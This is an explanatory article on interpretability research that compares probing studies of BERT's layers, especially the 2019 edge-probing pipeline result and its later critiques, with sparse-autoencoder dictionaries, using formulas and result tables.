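# Layer depth in language models: sparse dictionaries compared with the probing studies of BERT

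## What it means to say that a layer encodes something

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words in text. Most current ones are transformers, which process text through a stack of similar steps called layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers per word into another, and no engineer decides in advance what the numbers stand for. Researchers have been trying to work that out since the mid-2010s, often by studying BERT, a model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) of Google introduced in the paper *BERT*. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, reported that BERT's layers handle linguistic tasks in roughly the order of a traditional language-processing system, starting with parts of speech and ending with coreference. Sparse dictionaries, a newer technique, offer another way to study what each layer holds. Whether their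 results agree with the earlier ones depends a good deal on what someone means by "layer 5 encodes X".

### Layers and the residual stream

A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. These vectors make up layer 0. The layer 0 vector for "bank" does not depend on the neighbouring words, so it is the same for a river bank and a savings bank. Every later layer produces a new vector for each token. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers and 768 numbers in each activation, and the larger one has 24 layers and 1,024 numbers.

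Inside a layer, two components do the work. Attention brings in information from the vectors of other tokens. A small network known as an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the vector that is already there. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, with $h_\ell$ for the activations after layer $\ell$:

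$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Applying this from the bottom of the stack upwards gives

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \text{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right)$$

The activation at layer 5 is therefore the original embedding plus everything that layers 1 to 5 have added to it. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalisation, which changes the sizes of the terms more than the picture.)

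Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel between layers. What one layer adds to it stays there unless a later layer deletes it, and they saw hints that some components do this. They studied very small models without MLPs, but BERT has the same additive layout. If layer 2 adds the information that "brand" is a noun, that information can probably still be found at layer 5 or layer 9. Finding it at layer 5 is therefore weak evidence that layer 5 did anything with it.

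### BERT and the next-word models

To train BERT, Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens at random and had the model recover them from context. They replaced 80% of the chosen tokens with a mask symbol, replaced some of the others with random tokens, and left the rest unchanged. Because the model's task is to fill gaps, it can use the words on both sides of a gap, and it does so in every layer.

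GPT and later models such as Llama learn to predict the next token instead. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, because later tokens would reveal the answer. In the sentence "Disney is a global brand", BERT's vector for "Disney" can draw on "brand" from layer 1 onwards, but a next-token model's vector for "Disney" cannot do so at any layer. Anything the next-token model works out about the two words together must therefore be in the vector for "brand" or a later token.

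The two designs also differ in what the last layer has to predict. In BERT it is the word that belongs at the position itself, while in a next-word model it is the word after that position. For that reason alone, one would expect their late layers to hold different things.

It is hard to isolate how much reading direction matters for linguistic structure. *What Do You Learn from Context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) compared 12-layer BERT with GPT, which has a similar architecture, on a set of sentence-structure tasks. BERT scored about 2 points higher on average in F1, which combines precision and recall, but it had also trained on more kinds of text. Sparse dictionaries are hard to compare with the 2019 BERT results for a similar reason. Most published dictionaries describe next-word models, so both the method and the model usually differ.

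### The traditional pipeline

Before neural networks became the standard approach, software for analysing language often ran as a chain of separate programs, each working on the previous one's output. Tenney and colleagues turned the stages of that chain into labelling tasks and illustrated most of them with the same sentence: "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand."

| Stage | Question about the sentence | Answer |
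|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | What kind of word is "brand"? | Noun |
| Constituents | What kind of phrase is "is a global brand"? | Verb phrase |
| Dependencies | How does "it" relate to "brand"? | As its grammatical subject |
| Named entities | What kind of thing is "Disney"? | Organisation |
| Semantic roles | What role does "The important thing about Disney" fill for the verb "is"? | Arg1, one of a set of numbered roles |
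| Coreference | Do "Disney" and "it" refer to the same thing? | Yes |

A parse can be written down as constituents, which group words into phrases, or as dependencies, which link each word to the word it depends on. Semantic roles record who did what to whom. In another of their examples, "Mary pushed John", Mary is the pusher and John is the one pushed. Mary and John would keep those roles in "John was pushed by Mary", even though the grammatical subject changes.

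The later stages tend to need more of the sentence. A reader can guess that "brand" is a noun from the word alone, but to link "it" to "Disney", they have to compare the two mentions and rule out "the important thing" as a candidate.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a frozen model's activations to predict a label. Suppose the question is whether layer 5 of BERT holds parts of speech. The researcher takes sentences in which linguists have already tagged every word, runs them through BERT without changing BERT's weights, and saves the layer-5 vector of each token. The classifier, in its simplest form, is

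$$\hat{y} = g(W h_5 + b)$$

where $W$ and $b$ are the only numbers that training may adjust and $g$ turns the raw scores into a probability for each tag. The researcher then scores the probe on sentences it did not train on. Repeating all this at every layer produces a curve of accuracy against depth.

Freezing the model prevents training from rearranging BERT's layers to suit the task. Edge probing, the format that Tenney and colleagues devised, also limits the classifier's input to the vectors inside one or two marked spans. For the coreference question, the classifier would get only the vectors of "Disney" and "it", so it could use information about the rest of the sentence only if BERT had already moved that information into those vectors.

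Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that a probe's score depends on the probe, the probe's dataset, the model and the model's training data. A statement such as "Layer 5 has parts of speech at 90%" is therefore about all four. A flexible enough probe can also score well by memorising words, so later studies added controls.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse dictionary is a large set of directions, only a few of which are needed to rebuild any one activation. The usual way to learn one is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network made up of an encoder and a decoder. This section describes the version in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which applied it to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet.

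Take an activation $x$ with $D$ numbers. The encoder computes a strength for each of $F$ dictionary features, where $F$ is usually much larger than $D$:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\left(W^{enc}_i \cdot x + b^{enc}_i\right)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a feature is either off or on to some positive degree. The decoder then adds up the directions of the active features, each in proportion to its strength, to get an approximation of the original vector:

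$$\hat{x} = b^{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, W^{dec}_i$$

Training runs over a large store of activations and adjusts all the weights to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\, \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, \|W^{dec}_i\|_2 \right]$$

The first term is the rebuilding error. The second penalizes active features, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. It uses the features' strengths instead of counting the active features because a count gives no useful gradient for training. Without the factor $\|W^{dec}_i\|_2$, the length of the feature's direction, the network could lower the penalty with no gain in sparsity by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to match.

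Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the vectors rebuilt from them accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never fired on a sample of ten million tokens.

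A sparse dictionary learns its features without labels. A person or another language model names a feature afterwards by looking at the passages on which it fires most strongly and proposing what they have in common. One feature in Claude fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and another on trains, ferries and tunnels.

The main difference between the two methods is that a probe starts from labels and a dictionary does not. A probe can therefore find only the properties its designer thought to test for. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, note that there is no particular reason to expect the stages of the traditional NLP pipeline to be the properties that matter most inside a given model. A dictionary is not limited to properties chosen in advance, but its features need not match any linguistic category. Feature 700 at layer 5 also has no built-in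 counterpart at layer 6, so someone has to interpret the features afresh for every new dictionary, whereas probes can use one tagged corpus for every layer of every model.

Some designs fall between ordinary probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *Beyond Decodability* (2026) distinguishes the usual "decoding" probe, which predicts a property from an activation, from an "encoding" probe, which predicts the activation from labelled properties. Like the decoder half of an SAE, the encoding probe reconstructs the activation, but it uses categories chosen beforehand.

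### Four meanings of "layer 5 encodes X"

Belinkov complained that probing papers used words such as "quality" and "readability" without defining them. Papers also use "encodes" without defining it, and work on sparse dictionaries has given the word more meanings.

In the weakest sense, saying that layer 5 encodes X means that a probe on that layer's activations predicts X well. Because the residual stream carries information forward, this will often be true of many consecutive layers, so a successful probe is weak evidence of where the model computed X. A failed probe is even less conclusive, because the information may be present in a form that the probe cannot detect.

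A stronger claim is that X can be read off at layer 5 for the first time. Testing this requires a comparison with the layers below, and the result depends on how the comparison is made. In the BERT study by Tenney and colleagues, 89% of part-of-speech tags were already correct at layer 0, from the word alone. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, instead measured what a layer adds to the word's own embedding. By this measure, parts of speech remain accessible at deeper layers than earlier probing had suggested, although the network itself is the same.

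Someone who works with dictionaries may mean a third thing, that layer 5 has a dedicated dictionary feature for X, one that fires on X and on little else. If such a feature exists, X can certainly be read off there, since the feature's own row of encoder weights already serves as a linear probe. The reverse does not follow. A linear probe with weights $w$, applied to a rebuilt activation, computes

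$$w \cdot \hat{x} = w \cdot b^{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\,\left(w \cdot W^{dec}_i\right)$$

which is a weighted vote of all the active features. A probe for nouns could succeed by adding up hundreds of features for particular nouns and noun endings, with no noun feature among them. Whether a dedicated feature turns up also depends on the size of the dictionary and on the penalty $\lambda$, neither of which is a fact about the model.

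Lastly, "encodes" may mean that the model uses X at layer 5, so that removing X would change its behaviour. The general problem with probing, according to *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is that it relies on information (activity that correlates with something upstream) when the question is often about use (a role further downstream). A model's activations can contain information that the model doesn't use at all. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example and so could not help with the task. Probes still recovered the property from the models' activations.

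BERT provides a clearer example. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased one property at a time from BERT's final activations. They fitted a linear probe, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated the process until no linear probe could do better than guessing the most common label. Erasing coarse part-of-speech tags cut BERT's accuracy at naming the word in each position from 94.1% to 61.9%. Deleting an equal number of random directions reduced it only to 89.7%, so most of the drop came from losing part-of-speech information. A probe could also identify the beginnings of phrases with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the more common answer, but erasing this information left word prediction at 94.2%, slightly above the original 94.0%. When the word to be named was masked, erasing the same information lowered accuracy by less than one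 percentage point.

Even that result applies only to the end of the network. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer depend on them by the last. Barez and colleagues caution that unchanged behaviour can also mean that the model holds a second copy of the information elsewhere. Dictionaries allow a similar test, in which researchers turn a feature up or down and observe the output, as Templeton and colleagues did with the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Without such a test, a feature with a convincing name is evidence of what information is present, but doesn't show that the model relies on it.

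Most disagreements over what BERT's layers do come from switching between these meanings. The 2019 pipeline-order claim is based on probes, so it relies on the first two meanings. Tenney and colleagues describe the result with words like "processed" and "resolved", which suggest the fourth, although they warn in the same paper that observing a pattern "does not tell us how it is used". A noun feature in a late layer would not refute the claim, since the residual stream can carry early results that far. Nor would a dictionary with no coreference feature show that coreference is missing from the layer.

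## The 2019 edge-probing study of BERT

Ian Tenney and his co-authors published two papers on BERT in 2019. *What Do You Learn from Context?*, the edge-probing paper, introduced a set of probing tasks and measured how well BERT and three other models did on them overall. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, the layer study, Tenney, Das and Pavlick reused those tasks to study which of BERT's layers hold the information needed for them.

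In the edge-probing paper, Tenney and colleagues gave their probes BERT's activations in two forms, the top layer joined to layer 0 and a weighted mixture of all the layers. On phrase labels, the 24-layer BERT had an F1 score of 80.1 with the two joined layers and 87.0 with the mixture. They concluded that the most useful information was in the intermediate layers.

### How edge probing works

An "edge" in edge probing is a labelled link in a graph. Linguists can draw a sentence's parse or semantic roles as a graph over its words, and edge probing turns each link into a separate question. The question consists of one or two spans of words, and the answer is their label or labels. In "I eat strawberry ice cream", the spans "eat" and "strawberry ice cream" have the label Arg1, because the ice cream is what someone eats. Questions about parts of speech or entities need only one span.

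The frozen BERT first produces its vectors for the whole sentence. A learned linear map then shrinks each vector to 256 numbers. Each of the two spans has its own map, so the probe can extract different information from a verb and from its object. Next, the probe condenses each span into one vector,

$$r = \sum_{i \in \text{span}} a_i\, e_i$$

where $e_i$ is the shrunken vector of token $i$ and the learned weights $a_i$ add up to 1. A small two-layer network takes the span vectors and outputs a probability for every possible label. It treats each label as its own yes-or-no question, so several labels can hold at once.

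The researchers supply the correct spans, so the probe does not have to identify where a phrase begins or which words might refer to the same thing. Tenney and colleagues therefore warn against comparing its scores with those of software that does the full task. The two-layer network is also more flexible than a linear probe, so it is more able to learn a task by itself.

### The eight tasks

The layer study used eight tasks, six of which are the stages of the traditional pipeline, from part of speech to coreference. The other two are about meaning and have no fixed place in that pipeline. Semantic proto-roles replace the single role label with a list of properties. In "It endorsed the White House strategy", for example, Tenney and colleagues mark "it" as aware of the event and as still existing afterwards. In relation classification, the task is to identify how two things in a sentence are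 connected. In "The burst has been caused by water hammer pressure", the relation is cause and effect.

Five tasks use OntoNotes 5.0, a large hand-annotated collection of English text. The table gives the size of each task and the edge-probing paper's test scores for the 24-layer BERT. The probe had only the context-free word vectors in the "layer 0" column and a mixture of all the layers in the next column.

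| Task | Dataset | Labels | Training targets | F1, layer 0 | F1, all layers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | OntoNotes | 48 | 2.1 million | 88.1 | 96.9 | 8.8 |
| Constituents | OntoNotes | 30 | 1.9 million | 69.0 | 87.0 | 18.0 |
| Dependencies | English Web Treebank | 49 | 204,000 | 80.2 | 95.4 | 15.2 |
| Named entities | OntoNotes | 18 | 128,000 | 91.8 | 96.5 | 4.7 |
| Semantic roles | OntoNotes | 66 | 599,000 | 76.5 | 92.3 | 15.8 |
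| Coreference | OntoNotes | 2 | 248,000 | 75.7 | 91.4 | 15.7 |
| Proto-roles | SPR1, from the Penn Treebank | 18 | 7,600 | 79.6 | 85.8 | 6.2 |
| Relations | SemEval 2010, Task 8 | 19 | 6,900 | 56.2 | 82.4 | 26.2 |

The layer study divides the gain from context, shown in the last column, among the layers. For proto-roles, a gain of 6.2 points over 24 layers averages about a quarter of a point per layer, while the 95% confidence interval on a single score is about one point either way. Neighbouring layers share the same test examples, so the noise in their difference is probably smaller than that, but the place of proto-roles among the layers is still much less certain than that of parts of speech.

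The "semantic" tasks are also not purely semantic. Semantic roles can be core, such as the pusher and the pushed, or non-core, such as purpose and cause. Core roles follow grammar closely, and context helped much more with them. It raised 24-layer BERT's score from 76.3 to 94.6 on core roles, but only from 76.9 to 86.9 on non-core roles. Tenney and colleagues also suspected that key words such as "caused" reveal many relations. They tested this on ELMo, an older model built from recurrent networks. Adding an unordered list of the sentence's words to the layer 0 probe produced more than 70% of the full ELMo model's improvement.

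Much of the benefit of context comes from words very close by. In another test on ELMo, a probe used only the context-free vectors of a word and its two neighbours on each side. Averaged over the tasks, it closed 79% of the gap between a probe without the neighbours' vectors and the full model. The share was lower for coreference and proto-roles, which depend more on distant words. If BERT is similar, a layer could raise the scores considerably just by mixing in adjacent words.

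### Two ways to locate a task

The layer study applied these tasks to both public sizes of BERT, with 12 and 24 layers, and located each task in two ways. In the first, Tenney and colleagues trained a probe on a mixture of all the layers. For task $\tau$, the probe's input for token $i$ is

$$h_{i,\tau} = \gamma_\tau \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\tau^{(\ell)}\, h_i^{(\ell)}, \qquad s_\tau = \text{softmax}(a_\tau)$$

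where $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the token's activation at layer $\ell$ and $L$ is the number of layers. Training adjusts the numbers $a_\tau$ along with the rest of the probe. The softmax turns them into mixing weights, which are positive and add up to 1, and $\gamma_\tau$ rescales the result. Each task has one set of weights for all sentences. Their centre of gravity is the average layer number, with each layer counted according to its weight:

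$$E_s[\ell] = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell \cdot s_\tau^{(\ell)}$$

The other method is cumulative scoring. It uses a series of probes, $P^{(0)}, P^{(1)}, \dots, P^{(L)}$, where $P^{(\ell)}$ may mix only layers 0 to $\ell$. For the larger BERT that means 25 probes per task, or 200 altogether. The differential score of a layer is the improvement that comes from adding it:

$$\Delta^{(\ell)} = \text{Score}(P^{(\ell)}) - \text{Score}(P^{(\ell-1)})$$

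The expected layer is the average layer number, weighted by these improvements:

$$E_\Delta[\ell] = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell \cdot \Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

The expected layer estimates where a probe first gets an example right, among the examples that need context. Examples the probe can answer from layer 0 drop out of the sum. The expected layer for parts of speech therefore describes a minority of words, mostly the ambiguous ones.

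The made-up figures in this table show how far the two numbers can diverge when researchers probe a four-layer model for two tasks, A and B.

| Invented figures | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: score with layers up to here | 70 | 85 | 88 | 89 | 90 |
| A: differential score | – | 15 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| A: mixing weight | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
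| B: score with layers up to here | 60 | 64 | 68 | 72 | 76 |
| B: differential score | – | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B: mixing weight | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

For task A,

$$E_\Delta = \frac{1 \cdot 15 + 2 \cdot 3 + 3 \cdot 1 + 4 \cdot 1}{20} = 1.4$$

$$E_s = 0 \cdot 0.05 + 1 \cdot 0.10 + 2 \cdot 0.15 + 3 \cdot 0.40 + 4 \cdot 0.30 = 2.8$$

The same sums for task B give an expected layer of 2.5 and a centre of gravity of 2.0. Task A comes before task B by expected layer but after it by centre of gravity.

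Both numbers are correct. The probe gets most A examples right as soon as layer 1 is available, and the expected layer reflects that. But a probe with access to every layer need not rely most on the earliest sufficient one. Layer 3 probably still contains the information that layer 1 added, perhaps in a form that is easier to use, along with the information needed for the harder examples.

Task B also shows that an average can mislead when there is no peak. In a 24-layer model, perfectly even mixing weights have a centre of gravity of 12, and perfectly even gains have an expected layer of 12.5. A value near 12 can therefore mean "in the middle" or "everywhere". To tell these apart, Tenney and colleagues also measured how far the weights depart from an even spread, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

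$$K(s) = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s^{(\ell)} \log\left((L+1)\, s^{(\ell)}\right)$$

This quantity is 0 when every layer has the same weight and grows as the weight concentrates on a few layers. With natural logarithms, it is about 0.22 for task A and 0 for task B. The study also calculated it for the differential scores.

### What they found in the 24-layer model

Tenney and colleagues reported that the tasks followed pipeline order: parts of speech first, then constituents and dependencies, then semantic roles, then coreference. The position of named entities is less clear. The abstract lists them between parsing and semantic roles, but the sentence in the body that states the order omits them.

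Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) described the trend as consistent across both measures, but one measure supports it much more strongly than the other. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) calculated that the correlation with the pipeline order was 0.933 for the expected layer and only 0.319 for the centre of gravity.

The two measures also highlight different layers. For many tasks, most of the gains came in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attributed the early gains to shallow statistics, which let a probe guess many examples even if the difficult ones are not resolved until much later. Their explanation fits the ELMo result on neighbouring words. The study does not give a single location for, say, dependencies, because a probe can label most of them correctly with the first few layers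 but draws mainly on later layers when they are available.

For syntactic tasks, much of the mixing weight was on a few layers. For relations and proto-roles, the weights were almost even, and the scores kept improving across nearly all the layers. A probe could label many entities correctly at layer 1, but the harder cases required later layers, some of them much later.

Tenney and colleagues left open why the semantic tasks were so spread out across layers. BERT might have trouble forming the right abstractions for them, or semantic information might be inherently harder to localise. The datasets for proto-roles and relations were also small, so the probes may have had too few examples to learn which layers to weight most heavily.

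Tenney and colleagues also recommended combining probes with tests of the model's behaviour, since a probe can't show how BERT uses the information the probe finds. Some scores fell when a layer was added. This should not happen if a score measures only the information available, because each probe can use everything the previous one could. They suggested that the extra layer added distracting features and led the probe to overfit. A fall makes $\Delta^{(\ell)}$ negative, so the expected layer is no longer a true average.

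### "He smoked Toronto"

The averages show little about individual sentences, so Tenney and colleagues followed the probes' predictions from layer to layer for single sentences from OntoNotes. Predictions change little for most sentences, since 89% of part-of-speech tags are correct at layer 0. They therefore used a heuristic to pick out ambiguous sentences.

One example sentence began "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits". The text is in lower case because the study used the version of BERT that ignores capitals. On its own, "toronto" is a city, and the entity probe started with the label for cities, states and countries. By layers 2 to 3, the semantic-role probe had settled on Arg1 for "toronto", the label for the thing that "he" smoked. Between layers 3 and 7, the entity probe moved from the place label to "organisation", which is correct because "toronto" here means a sports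 team.

The traditional pipeline labels entities before semantic roles, but here the role was settled first and the entity label changed afterwards. Tenney and colleagues interpreted this as higher-level information correcting a lower-level decision.

BERT may have used the verb's roles to reinterpret "toronto", but the example isn't enough to establish this. The two probes were trained separately, and the order of their predictions is only a correlation. "Playoffs" and "hits" are strong clues that the sentence is about sport, and BERT could have used them to reinterpret "toronto" without the verb's roles. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to remove the role information and see whether the entity label still changed.

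The other example on the poster for the paper, "china today blacked out a cnn interview", is closer to the traditional pipeline order. "China Today" is the name of a broadcaster, but "today" at first looks like a common noun and a date. The part-of-speech probe switched from common to proper noun in layers 3 to 5, and the entity probe switched from date to organisation in layers 4 to 5. The role probe began to label "china today" as the agent of "blacked out" only in layers 6 to 9. All three probes gave wrong answers before these changes.

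The abstract says that BERT "can and often does" adjust the pipeline in this way. The paper's selected sentences support the claim that it can, but showing that it often does would require a count over a representative sample, which the paper doesn't include.

### Other tests of the same idea

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), at the French institute Inria, reached a similar conclusion with simpler probes. *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?* tested the 12-layer BERT on ten whole-sentence tasks, sorted into surface, syntactic and semantic groups. For each layer, they trained a classifier using only the vector of the special token at the start of BERT's input.

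| Group | Task | Accuracy at layer 1 | Best accuracy (layer) | Accuracy at layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Sentence length | 93.9 | 96.2 (3) | 69.5 |
| Surface | Which words are present | 24.9 | 69.8 (4) | 49.1 |
| Syntactic | Depth of the parse tree | 35.9 | 41.3 (6) | 34.7 |
| Syntactic | Sequence of top-level phrases | 63.6 | 84.1 (7) | 76.5 |
| Syntactic | Disturbed word order | 50.3 | 87.0 (9) | 86.4 |
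| Semantic | Tense | 82.2 | 90.0 (9) | 89.5 |
| Semantic | Number of the subject | 77.6 | 88.1 (6) | 84.0 |
| Semantic | Number of the object | 76.7 | 82.2 (7) | 78.7 |
| Semantic | A randomly replaced noun or verb | 49.9 | 65.2 (12) | 65.2 |
| Semantic | Swapped clauses | 53.9 | 78.7 (9) | 74.9 |

Jawahar and colleagues concluded that BERT captures surface properties in its lowest layers, syntax in the middle ones and meaning in the highest. The table supports the claim about surface properties better than the other two. Both surface tasks peak by layer 4, but the syntactic tasks and four of the five semantic tasks all peak at layers 6 to 9. Grammatical number is also an odd property to class as semantic.

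Using a single token makes the results even harder to interpret. Which words a sentence contains is one of its most basic properties, but the score for it at layer 1 is only 24.9%, because the information is still in the vectors of the words themselves and hasn't reached the special token. Some of the later peaks may have the same cause.

As a check, Jawahar and colleagues ran the same tests on a BERT with random weights. At layer 12, the random network beat the trained one by 21.4 points on the sentence-length test. Training seems to remove such simple information from the upper layers, or at least make it harder to extract.

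They also found that depth can vary widely within one linguistic phenomenon, subject–verb agreement. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb has to agree with "keys" although "cabinet" is closer. With no misleading noun in between, a classifier could predict the verb's number with 90.9% accuracy at layer 1, and the best layer reached 95.7%. With four misleading nouns, accuracy was 20% at layer 1 and peaked at 48.9% at layer 9. A task can therefore seem to be handled in early or late layers depending on how many hard examples its dataset contains. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (*Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, 2021) reproduced the expected-layer results on the 12-layer BERT but rejected the pipeline interpretation for related reasons.

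In one experiment, Jawahar and colleagues grouped vectors without using labels, which brings the method closer to a sparse dictionary. They sorted vectors for 3,000 phrases and 500 other spans into ten clusters and checked how well the clusters matched the types of phrase. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the score fell from 0.38 at layer 1 to 0.19 at layer 12. Vectors therefore differ more prominently by phrase type in the early layers than in the late ones. This agrees with the layer study, which placed constituents early, although a property can become less prominent and still be easy for a probe to find.

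De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, repeated the probing on Dutch text with a Dutch BERT and with the multilingual BERT, which Google trained on 104 languages. They tested parts of speech, dependencies, entities and coreference. In both models, these tasks followed roughly the same order across the layers as in the English BERT. The mixing weights always peaked at an earlier layer in the multilingual model than in the Dutch one, so the order of the tasks seems more stable across models than the specific layers where the weights peak.

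de Vries and colleagues also trained probes on single layers and found something that mixtures hide. At some layers, accuracy rose for the mixing probe but fell for the single-layer probe. The layer had added something new while making older information harder to get at. A mixing probe can make up for such a loss by going back to an earlier layer, so cumulative scoring detects what each layer adds but not what it discards.

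They then looked more closely at parts of speech. On 85% of the Dutch test words, all 26 single-layer probes (13 for each model) gave the right tag. All the differences between layers came from the remaining 1,720 words, and the pattern varied by part of speech. Scores for closed classes, such as pronouns and determiners, rose over about six layers and then held steady. Scores for verbs kept improving over more layers than scores for nouns. Adjectives and adverbs became harder to identify in the later layers, and the probes confused nouns with adjectives more often in the second half of the network than in the first. Part of speech therefore has no single layer even within one model, and an average over all the tags hides these differences.

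### Four separable claims

The phrase "BERT rediscovers the pipeline" combines several claims, and evidence against one of them need not count against the others.

1. Averaged over many examples, the stages come in a fixed order. Only a comparison between layers can test this, so a dictionary trained on a single layer has almost no bearing on it.
2. Syntax is localised in a few layers. Syntactic features at many depths would not refute this by themselves. It would matter more if removing those features changed the model's output at every depth.
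3. Semantic information is spread over nearly the whole network. The near-even profiles of proto-roles and relations are the main evidence, and each of those tasks had fewer than 8,000 training targets. A dictionary, which needs no labels in training, could provide a more independent check.
4. Individual decisions can depart from the order, with later-stage information revising an earlier-stage label. This needs a method that follows single sentences through the layers and can intervene on them, since average scores would look the same either way.

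## Controls and re-analyses of the BERT result

The pipeline-order claim depends on probe scores, and several groups have since examined what can be inferred from such scores. The claim holds up fairly well in its weaker form, that on average a small probe needs more of BERT's layers to label coreference than to label parts of speech. The stronger form, that syntax and meaning occupy different ranges of layers, has much less support.

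### Control tasks

When a probe gets 97% of part-of-speech tags right, it may have found them in the activations, or it may have learned from its training sentences which tag each word usually has. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to estimate how much a probe can memorise. They gave every word in the vocabulary one random tag out of 45, which it kept in every sentence. If "dog" drew the tag for prepositions, it counted as a preposition everywhere. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

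$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

They tested probes on ELMo, an older recurrent model with two layers above its context-free word vectors. On layer 1, a linear probe predicted 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones correctly, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy. The edge-probing classifier that Tenney and colleagues used on BERT also has a hidden layer, so its scores may reflect a good deal of memorisation.

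That would matter little for the order of the layers if memorising were equally easy at all of them. In ELMo it isn't:

| Part of speech in ELMo | Linear probe: real tags | Linear probe: random tags | Linear probe: selectivity | Hidden-layer probe: real tags | Hidden-layer probe: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| Layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
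| Layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

Probes on layer 1 are slightly more accurate, but those on layer 2 are clearly more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify the word itself more easily from layer 1 and uses it as a clue to the tag. Layer 1's small lead may therefore have nothing to do with how well it represents parts of speech. If BERT behaves the same way, an early peak for parts of speech partly reflects where words are easiest to recognise. Memorisation does not explain every advantage of layer 1, though. In the task of finding the word that each word depends on, a bilinear probe (the counterpart of a linear one for pairs of words) was 5 points more accurate on layer 1 than on layer 2, with almost the same selectivity on both.

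Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that control tasks remove the ambiguity of real language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but its random tag never changes, so a lookup table solves the task about as well as any method can. Choosing probes for selectivity then favours those that are bad at memorising, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports an anomalous result for a probe that works by prompting the model. It scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

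Researchers still use the method. Barez and colleagues present it as a baseline for probes in their 2026 survey. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts it to probes that could rely on a state's position in a chain of reasoning. Its controls randomise labels by position instead of by word.

### Can a later layer contain more information?

Pimentel and colleagues also raised a more basic objection. They define what a probe should measure as mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about a label $T$ that comes from knowing a representation $R$:

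$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

BERT computes its activations from the sentence $S$ and nothing else, and processing can never add information about the label. If no two sentences produce identical activations, which is a mild assumption for vectors of real numbers, one could in principle also recover the sentence from them. So

$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;\text{BERT}(S)) \ge I\left(T;\text{BERT}^{-1}(\text{BERT}(S))\right) = I(T;S)$$

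and all of these quantities are equal. The argument works for layer 1 as well as for layer 24. A word's vector at layer 0 identifies only the word, but from layer 1 onwards the amount of information would be the same at every layer and for every task. By this definition, there is no pipeline order to discover.

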